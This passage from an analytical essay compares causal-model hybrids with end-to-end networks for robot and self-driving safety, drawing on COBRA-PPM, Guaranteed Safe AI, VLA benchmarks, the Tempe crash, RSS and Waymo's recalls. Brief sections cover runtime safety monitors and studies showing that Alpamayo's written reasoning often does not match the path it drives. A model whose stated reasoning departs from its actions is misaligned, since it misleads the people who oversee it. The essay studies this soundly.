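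If a plan relies on ten independent facts and each is 95 percent certain, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Looking again helps, but Wu and Yu found that each look removed only about 29 percent of the remaining uncertainty, so reducing it from 0.6 to below 0.3 takes three looks. The guarantee also depends on accurate probabilities. If they are off by 0.1 on average, the method ensures only that uncertainty will fall below 0.4.

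The system succeeded in 94, 90 and 88 percent of trials on three stacking tasks, 10 to 14 points better than the strongest planner based on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an established approach. It did so with mediocre perception, which scored 0.68 out of 1 for recognising facts. Gathering extra information improved results by 4.7 to 10.0 percent. With 50 trials per task, that is about two to five extra successes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The planner also reasons about yes-or-no facts and doesn't simulate physics, so the result doesn't show how well a hybrid would handle uncertainty about an overhang or a mass.

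Uncertainty about the law is harder to pass forward. One could keep several candidate programs and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bai and Xiong tried something similar. They ran five short experiments where their six candidates disagreed most, then chose the program whose predictions came closest to the outcomes. This changed the choice in 15 of 24 comparisons, and the new choice led to better plans in six and worse plans in six. Disagreement also can't reveal a fault that nearly all the candidates share, such as the missing wall.

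### Replacing each part with the truth

To find out which fault matters most, researchers could build one hybrid and replace its parts with correct versions. The scene state can come from the camera or from exact measurement, the constants from fitting or from weighing and testing the objects, and the law from an agent or from an expert. Researchers would need to test all eight combinations, because the Push-T runs showed that correcting one part can make the whole system worse while another part is still wrong.

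The test should use real objects, including a cloth and a container of liquid, and should score the system on situations missing from its recordings, such as a box with the weight at one end or a ball rolling toward the edge of the table. An end-to-end network should get the same recordings and the same planner. If giving the hybrid the true scene states is enough to bring it close to its best performance, better cameras and perception networks will answer most of the objection. If the hybrid fails in the new situations until an expert supplies the physical law, coding agents can't yet write the causal model on their own. The researchers should also compare the system's stated risks with what happens. For example, actions that it gives a 10 percent chance of failure should fail about one time in ten.

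## Do robots that predict with a causal model act more safely?

Predicting that a box will fall makes a robot safer only if the robot acts on the prediction. Defenders of hybrids therefore need a rule for choosing actions as well as a model. For each candidate action *a*, the robot simulates many versions of the scene that fit its observation *z* and works out how often they end in harm. It then considers only the actions for which

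P(harm | do(*a*), *z*) ≤ limit

and stops or asks for help if there are none. For the evenly filled box and a camera with a typical error of 1 cm, a limit of 1 percent would rule out a measured overhang of 9 cm but allow one of about 7.7 cm. The WhatIf planner of Yang and colleagues uses a similar limit.

Researchers report several measures as evidence that a robot is safe. Task success is the share of attempts that reach the goal. The accident rate is how often the robot drops, breaks or hits something, whether or not it reaches the goal. Tests under distribution shift measure how much either figure changes when the layout, lighting or camera angle differs from training. A robot can succeed at a task and still cause an accident, such as knocking over a vase while putting a cup on a shelf. A robot that stops whenever it is uncertain rarely hurts anyone, but it never completes the task.

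### COBRA-PPM: where to put the next block

*A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot system, later named COBRA-PPM, that follows this rule closely. Its task is to add a block to a tower without making the tower fall. The robot can't measure the tower or place a block exactly, so the model includes both kinds of error.

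The model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which, with a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The old tower, the robot's action and a random placement error determine the new tower. The new tower and a random measurement error determine what the camera reports. To calculate the new tower, the network runs a physics engine, PyBullet. The robot chooses a position as follows:

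1. The camera reads a printed marker on each block and estimates the block's position.
2. The system lays a grid of 25 candidate positions over the top of the tower.
3. For each candidate, it draws 50 versions of what might happen, each with its own measurement and placement errors, and simulates them.
4. From these runs it estimates the probability that the tower will stay up, and rejects any candidate below 80 percent.
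5. It keeps the remaining candidates within 20 percentage points of the best one and aims for the middle of the area they cover.

The researchers first tested prediction alone on 1,000 simulated towers of three blocks. The model classified 88.6 percent of them correctly. The most important mistakes for safety are the towers it called stable that fell. These made up 4.5 percent of the towers it called stable, which works out to about 8 percent of all unstable towers. The researchers apparently used the same 1,000 towers to choose the cut-off between "stable" and "unstable", so the model may be slightly less accurate than these figures suggest.

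A simulated Toyota robot then used COBRA-PPM to add a third block to 50 different towers, ten times each. It succeeded in 94.2 percent of the 500 trials, compared with 74.4 percent for a simple rule that always aims for the centre of the top block. That rule can fail when the lower blocks are off-centre, because the middle of the top block may not be over a firm base. With no placement error, COBRA-PPM succeeded on all 50 towers and the simple rule on 35.

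This is good evidence that simulating the tower works better than ignoring its physics. The causal diagram probably contributed little. The robot chooses its action from the observation alone, so no hidden factor, such as the careful packer's feel for the weight, affects both the action and the outcome. A program that ran PyBullet with the same random errors and no diagram would give the same probabilities. The diagram would matter more if the robot had to learn from placements somebody else chose.

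### A good choice can rest on a bad estimate of risk

Cannizzaro and colleagues measured 250 simulated placements to set the size of the placement error. The typical error was 1.79 cm in one horizontal direction, 2.77 cm in the other and 0.15 cm vertically. They used the average, 1.57 cm, for all three, which understates the danger because horizontal errors make a tower fall. The blocks are 7.5 cm wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, a block aimed at the middle of another will land with its centre past either of two opposite edges about 2 percent of the time with the averaged error, and about 18 percent of the time with the 2.77 cm error. In the trials, 5.8 percent of placements failed, so the 18 percent estimate can't be right either.

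The researchers found that simplifying the errors reduced performance only slightly. This makes sense for choosing among 25 positions, because the best position still ranks first if every estimate is too optimistic by a similar amount. Excess optimism matters more for a safety limit, which depends on the probability itself. A robot that estimates a 2 percent risk as 0.5 percent will accept an action that a 1 percent limit should have ruled out.

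The 80 percent threshold is also far too loose for work near people, since it allows a one-in-five chance of collapse. The robot placed a block in all 500 trials, so the trials didn't test whether it would stop when every option was too dangerous.

Cannizzaro and colleagues also ran the system on a real Toyota robot without retuning it. This shows that the software works outside the simulator, but they don't report the number of trials, a success rate or a comparison. The blocks also carry printed markers, so the experiment avoids the hardest part of building a hybrid, which is getting a reliable scene state from ordinary images.

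In a later doctoral thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Cannizzaro (2025) argues that causal models can let robots act, imagine alternatives and explain themselves. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) cites COBRA-PPM in work on robots that move among people. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) draws on earlier work that runs physics inside a probabilistic program.

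### Guaranteed Safe AI

Fifty simulated runs can't establish that an action is very safe. If all 50 towers stay up, the risk of collapse could still be nearly 6 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, the robot would need about 3,000 runs without a collapse. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want something stronger than a sample. Their large group of authors includes Tenenbaum and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three parts:

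- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable. For the box, it might require that the chance of anything falling within a metre of a person stays below 1 in 1,000.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

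The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its proposed actions. An end-to-end network could therefore generate a robot's movements, while the verifier uses an explicit causal model to determine which ones to allow.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models and verifiers. Their scale for world models rises from no model through a trained black-box simulator to causal models that human experts have checked, and then to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Sampling that would converge on the right answer if it ran forever gets 6, and they want at least 8 for a strong guarantee. COBRA-PPM would score well for its model but fall short on verification because it relies on 50 samples.

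Specifications for robots can be fairly easy to write. Engineers already use probabilistic guarantees against collisions, for example. But "harm" is much harder to define. A simple stand-in, such as a limit on contact force, can stop matching what people care about once a capable system optimises around it.

### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about a model applies to the world only where the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the difference. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in the world with probability at least

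(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.001, the formula guarantees 99 percent over ten steps. But *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) considers a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, for which the formula guarantees almost nothing. A 99 percent guarantee for the whole day requires an *ε* of about one in a million. This is a worst case, since many errors in a model do no harm, but it shows how accurate a model has to be for a proof to be useful over a working day.

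Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) notes that engineers proved the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain faults, but had no proof that the rover would land. He also argues that a strong guarantee needs detailed data about starting conditions, which is often the hardest thing to obtain. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates of failure rates, but he objects to calling them guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

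Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this, replying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a written model at least makes them visible. Their co-author Nora Ammann adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't.

The box shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. If its centre of mass may be anywhere along its 20 cm length, the only placement that is safe in every case is flush with the edge. If the robot first tips the box and establishes that the centre of mass is within 2 cm of the middle, it can safely allow an overhang of 8 cm without knowing the exact position. But greater uncertainty leaves the robot fewer safe options, and the guarantee still fails if the contents slide or somebody bumps the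 table.

For such surprises, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares the robot's observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler, more cautious program when they disagree. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the main system won't reach a state from which the cautious program can't recover. This seems the most practical version of the proposal for robots, provided the trouble develops slowly enough to catch.

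### A programme that turned towards software

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally focused on systems that control physical equipment. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models were improving so fast that he no longer saw much value in funding a team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and widened the programme's scope to include software, hardware and other fields.

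In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million was moved from training models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks international agreement on making powerful AI pass through verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. The programme now puts cybersecurity first and lists robotics in human environments as one of many possible applications. It is due to end in late 2027.

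Formal proof has a better record with software. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such verification protects a machine from hackers, but it doesn't show that the machine will predict a fall correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and calls them challenging to build. The proposal explains clearly what a safety guarantee would require, but so far it offers no evidence that robots built this way have fewer accidents.

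### What success rates hide

The main alternative in robotics is the vision-language-action model (VLA), an end-to-end network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually report how often a VLA completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two standard sets of simulated tasks unchanged, but also recorded what happened during each run. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, a bystander object moved more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees when the task didn't require it.

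Of the 18 VLAs tested on tabletop tasks, 15 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. These 15 still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 percent of runs. On kitchen tasks, nine VLAs broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of their successful runs. The table gives some of the individual results.

| VLA and setting | Task success | Runs with no rule broken | Successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, tabletop | 69.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
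| GR00T-N1.7, tabletop | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, kitchen | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

A robot's success rate is a poor substitute for measuring its safety. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the best success rate in the kitchen but came sixth of nine for safety. It completed almost twice as many tasks as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and was no safer. Success and safety are still related, since 58 percent of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22 percent of successful ones.

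These aren't accident rates either, because they count harmless violations such as nudging a neighbouring cup by 6 mm. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every VLA broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule was at fault. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate. In a trial on a real robot arm that checked two kinds of rule, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The problem therefore occurs outside simulators too, but 26 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

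Fan and colleagues also showed that a VLA can become safer without a causal model to check its actions. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting positions, and trained a VLA to prefer the safe one. On 200 new test runs, the share that broke no rules rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training attempts, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. This supports the case for end-to-end networks, although the safety labels came from a physics simulator with access to the true forces and positions.

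Another of their results supports predicting harm before acting. On the tabletop, a force typically exceeded its limit for only one control step, with little gradual build-up, so a monitor that waits for an abnormal force reading would usually react too late. Tilted and displaced objects tended to stay that way for dozens of steps, which gives a monitor a better chance of limiting that kind of damage.

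### Unfamiliar scenes

High scores on familiar tasks can also come from shortcuts. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA with the instructions hidden. It succeeded in 92.3 percent of trials, compared with 96.2 percent for a version given the instructions. Evidently the starting scene was usually enough to determine the right movements. They also cite earlier studies in which released VLAs lost more than half their success rate after small changes in camera angle or the robot's starting position, and almost all of it when the objects were rearranged.

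Those results measure success, not safety, since a robot that fails in a new kitchen might simply stand still. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. It uses 66 simulated scenes with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects, and varies the layout, the wording of instructions and the visual conditions. Changes to the layout or visual conditions made the robots much less safe, while ordinary rewording had far less effect. The weaker VLAs also failed more dangerously, rather than simply doing less.

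The laws written into a hybrid system stay the same in a new scene, but its perception can still fail there, as PhysMind's results on Physion++ suggest. Lyu and colleagues likewise conclude that safety depends on perception and control, and that adding a filter afterwards isn't enough.

### No direct comparison of accidents

No published trial seems to have given a hybrid and a VLA the same physical tasks and compared how often each causes harm. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), collects comparisons between VLAs and robot programs written by coding agents. The programs tend to do better when a task's structure changes, and in several long tasks, but these comparisons also measure success rather than harm. Most of the programs also choose actions without simulating the consequences.

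The closest evidence to a direct test comes from robots that follow directions through buildings, given in everyday language. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) tested five navigation systems, each with and without a separate collision guard. When collisions blocked the robot's path, the guard cut the number of steps with a collision by 62 to 98 percent and raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. When the simulator let robots slide along walls, the guard didn't change the success rate, but it raised the share of successes without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

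This is encouraging for checking actions before taking them, since the check was the only change to the navigation system. However, predicting a collision with a wall is much easier than predicting a tower's fall. Pham found that depth measurements and the robot's recent movements gave the best warning of a collision, so a good check may need little besides geometry. He also found that there was rarely a safe alternative close to the robot's preferred move, so rejecting a dangerous action isn't enough, and the robot also needs a way to find a different plan.

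Real accidents are harder to study because they should be rare. If one robot caused harm once in 1,000 movements and another once in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 movements from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could run that many in a simulator, but the hybrid would have an unfair advantage if the same physics engine were used to plan its actions and evaluate the results. Cannizzaro and colleagues avoided this by planning in PyBullet and testing in a separate simulator, Gazebo. A larger trial could also use separate simulators for planning and testing, compare the hybrid with a VLA, and count the harm done in failed runs as well as successful ones.

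## What road vehicles show

Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. Companies have built them both as end-to-end networks and as staged systems. In a staged system, one part lists the objects around the car, another predicts how each will move, and a third plans a path. This resembles a hybrid of neural perception and a causal model, although trained networks often make the predictions.

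### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but never predicted that she would cross.

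Uber's software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would keep driving along its lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
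| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. When the label changed to "bicycle", the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms. Because the software could no longer avoid the collision,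 it also didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, and noted that Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The prediction error was therefore one of several failures.

The Uber crash is mixed evidence for hybrids, because the system already had an explicit list of objects and an explicit prediction step. The perception system mislabelled the woman, and a hand-written rule turned the wrong label into a wrong predicted path. But the engineers could find and change that rule. Uber's later software keeps an object's past positions when the label changes, and allows for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before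 impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers already knew.

### Copying the brake light

End-to-end driving networks often learn by imitation, training on recordings of human drivers to predict what the driver does next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan and colleagues, describes how this can teach a network the wrong cause. In the standard example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

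Suppose a recording has 300 frames, the driver brakes during 30 of them in a row, and the light shows what the driver was doing one frame earlier. A network that copies the light will be right in 298 frames, and wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends. But if that network drives the car, it will never brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the error in symbols:

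P(brake | light on) ≈ 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

Switching on a dashboard's brake light by hand doesn't make anybody brake. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that more data, such as a view of the dashboard, can therefore make a network that imitates drivers perform worse. Without that view, the network has to rely on something else that goes with braking, such as a pedestrian in the road.

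This is a form of shortcut learning, but the same correlation works well for predicting other cars, since a brake light ahead is a sign that the car is slowing. The correlation is misleading only when the network applies it to its own actions.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists real cases in which networks that receive the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and networks that receive past observations learn to repeat their last action. Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from confusion over causes or from the network's own actions taking it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Either way, each case has so far needed its own fix. De Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified settings. A more general remedy is to let the network drive while an expert supplies the correct action, but this is expensive.

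A planner that brakes because its model predicts a collision does not rely on the dashboard light. This gives hybrids an advantage over pure imitation, but not over every end-to-end network. A network trained by driving in a simulator will also learn that ignoring pedestrians leads to collisions, whether or not the light is on.

### A formula for following distance

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of mathematical rules for safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), Hasuo explains that obeying these rules is meant to guarantee, as a theorem, that a car avoids collisions. Like other formal guarantees, this one holds only when the model's assumptions are true.

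The simplest rule sets the distance to the car ahead:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

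Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If the car ahead is really travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors read 20, the last term should be 14.1 metres and the safe distance about 51.3 metres. The rear car then follows the rule exactly but is still 11 metres too close, because the rule used the wrong speed. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the rear car does the least the rule allows, the rear car will hit it at about 9 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

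The calculated safe distance also depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance at equal speeds drops from 40.4 metres to 12.8. A theorem cannot establish how slippery the road is, and if a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the distance rises to 58.8 metres.

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that RSS assumes the worst case, so it doesn't need to estimate what other road users intend. RSS also aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. The rules are useful because they can check the output of any planner, including an end-to-end network. At Tempe, though, a following-distance rule would probably have helped little while the software placed the woman outside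 the car's lane.

### Unseen obstacles in Fail2Drive

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested whether learned driving systems can handle obstacles they haven't met before. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales blocking the road. The average success rate of the seven learned systems fell from 63 percent on the original routes to 48 percent on the changed ones, and the average relative drop was 22.8 percent.

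| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar (laser distance sensor) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0, a learned planner | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D, written rules | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The PlanT 2.0 row is the most informative. The model received the objects' true positions from the simulator, so it made no perception errors, but its success rate still fell by almost a third. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign in the road, the model's combined driving score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around whatever blocks the lane. TransFuser++ made a similar mistake when vehicles blocked the road. In one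 case it correctly detected a vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed.

These failures support the case for hybrids, because an explicit check for whether the planned path overlaps a solid object would have caught both. The check wouldn't have caught every failure, because it only works on objects in the scene state. All four of the better-performing learned systems drove into walls across the road, most of which displayed a photograph of a road.

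The last row of the table favors written rules, but it isn't a fair test of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rules specifically to solve the new scenarios, to check that each one had a solution. The learned systems weren't allowed to train on those scenarios. A fairer comparison would use rules written before anybody had seen the new obstacles, and would give those rules real sensor data.

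The learned systems also handled some changes well. The combined score of the four better systems fell by 7.2 percent on average when they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, but by 53.6 percent when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. These tests used a simulator with limited variety, so larger networks trained on real roads may generalise better.

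### Alpamayo: written causes inside a network

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models try to give an end-to-end network some causal knowledge by training it on written explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA made the training data, which it calls Chains of Causation:

1. Select video clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, and find the moment just before the car's behaviour changes.
2. Record the things that influenced the decision, using only what was visible by that moment. This stops later events from entering the explanation.
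3. Choose the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes.
4. Combine the two in a sentence, for example that the car moves right to avoid construction barriers.

The model learns to write such a sentence and then produce a path. NVIDIA compared it with a version that learned only the paths. Each model proposed six paths for each of a set of difficult recordings. The closest of the six was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path for the model that wrote causes and 0.994 metres for the one that didn't, an improvement of about 12 percent.

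The results in simulation are less clear. The car left the road in 11 percent of 75 difficult scenes, down from 17 percent, a difference of four or five scenes. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 points. The distance driven between events that were the car's fault barely changed.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Rewarding only the quality of the written causes raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but lowered their agreement with the planned path from 0.62 to 0.53. Also rewarding agreement raised it to 0.85. These two rewards reduced close encounters only from 6.9 to 6.2 percent. Adding a direct penalty for unsafe paths reduced them to 3.7 percent, so most of the safety gain came from the penalty rather than from better explanations.

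Later tests cast more doubt on how much a model's stated reasoning affects its driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examined scenes in which the model's text said it would go left or right. Alpamayo 1.5 went the way it had stated in 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. A rival model, AutoVLA, did much better. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and rapid acceleration, into two driving models. Their planned paths hardly changed as long as they had either the camera images or the car's recent motion.

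However, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports that editing Alpamayo's text does change its path, and that adjusting the text's influence improves driving. These findings are compatible, because text can change the path in ways that don't match its meaning. Alpamayo links "a pedestrian is crossing" to "brake" only through a learned connection, which may not be reliable, whereas a structural causal model would link them with an equation.

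NVIDIA has since scaled the approach up in Alpamayo 2 Super, which it says has 34 billion parameters and an average error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples. According to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*, the model trained on about 3.7 million Chains of Causation and scored 1.50 in NVIDIA's simulator. Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.50, but on a different set of scenes, so the two scores aren't a reliable measure of progress.

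Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller in-car model, writes out its reasoning only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's driving by 48.9 percent over the best version trained without it. This again suggests that a network gains a great deal from training on the results of its own actions.

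### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the most extensive public safety record. Its design mixes the two approaches. Waymo says that large neural networks interpret the sensor data and propose a path, but that the system also represents objects and road features explicitly and checks the path separately. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, use detailed maps, and can request advice from remote staff.

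EVwire reports on a Waymo safety update covering more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers have on the same kinds of streets in the same cities. It puts the difference at 13 such crashes a week, which implies about 3 a week for Waymo and 16 for human drivers over the same distance.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96 percent fewer at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Although the company did the analysis, differences this large are good evidence that the whole service is safer than human driving on those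 streets.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, which leaves out freeways, where several of its recent problems occurred. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software had failed to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* adds that cars drove past signs announcing the closures. It was Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

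In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that cars entered closed lanes 11 times and are staying off freeways for now. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

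A closed lane resembles the altered construction sites in Fail2Drive, but the recall reports don't show which part of the system failed. The car may have missed the cones, or detected them and misjudged what they meant. Both hybrids and end-to-end networks could make either mistake.

### What a fleet's record can show

Even a perfect crash record would be weak evidence about whether a hybrid is safer than a single network. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways at once, including sensors, maps, operating area and remote help. A comparison with another driverless fleet would have the same problem. If a company with good maps also chose an explicit causal model, its low crash rate could come from either the maps or the model.

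Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most fleets. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that American companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

A company could isolate the effect of one design choice by randomly assigning two planners to otherwise identical cars. If cars with one planner had about 0.7 injury-causing crashes per million miles and the other planner halved that rate, the trial would need about 66 million miles with each planner to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so it could finish in about eight months. Detecting a difference in deaths or serious injuries would take far longer because they are much rarer. No company seems to have published such a trial, and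 it would be hard to justify putting passengers in cars with the planner that engineers expected to be worse.

Software updates are a weaker version of the same test, because the sensors, maps and staff stay much the same while the software changes. In late 2025 Waymo updated its cars after some had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining that fix in November 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The problem continued, but the incident count doesn't show that the update made the cars worse, because the growing fleet and closer scrutiny may have raised it.

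## Do causal models give explanations people can rely on?

After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could find the faulty rule in their software. Defenders of hybrids want to give people who don't read code a similar way to learn what went wrong. When a robot drops something and its owner asks why, a hybrid can give a counterfactual explanation by changing one factor, running its causal model again and reporting what would have been different.

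*Towards a Causal Probabilistic Framework for Prediction, Action-Selection & Explanations* (Cannizzaro, Routley and Kunze, 2023) proposes a way for a robot to explain failures in block stacking, the task that COBRA-PPM later addressed. After a tower falls, the robot would consider the tower's starting state, the camera's error, the gripper's error and the position it chose. It would then report the factor most likely to have been both necessary and sufficient for the fall.

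Suppose the robot tries to place one 7.5 cm block on the middle of another. The upper block falls if its centre lands more than 3.75 cm from the middle of the lower one. It lands 4 cm off-centre and falls. The robot works out that the camera misjudged the lower block's position by 1 cm and that the gripper missed its target by 3 cm in the same direction.

1. Remove the camera's error and keep everything else. The block lands 3 cm off and stays.
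2. Remove the gripper's error instead. The block lands 1 cm off and stays, so this fall needed both errors.
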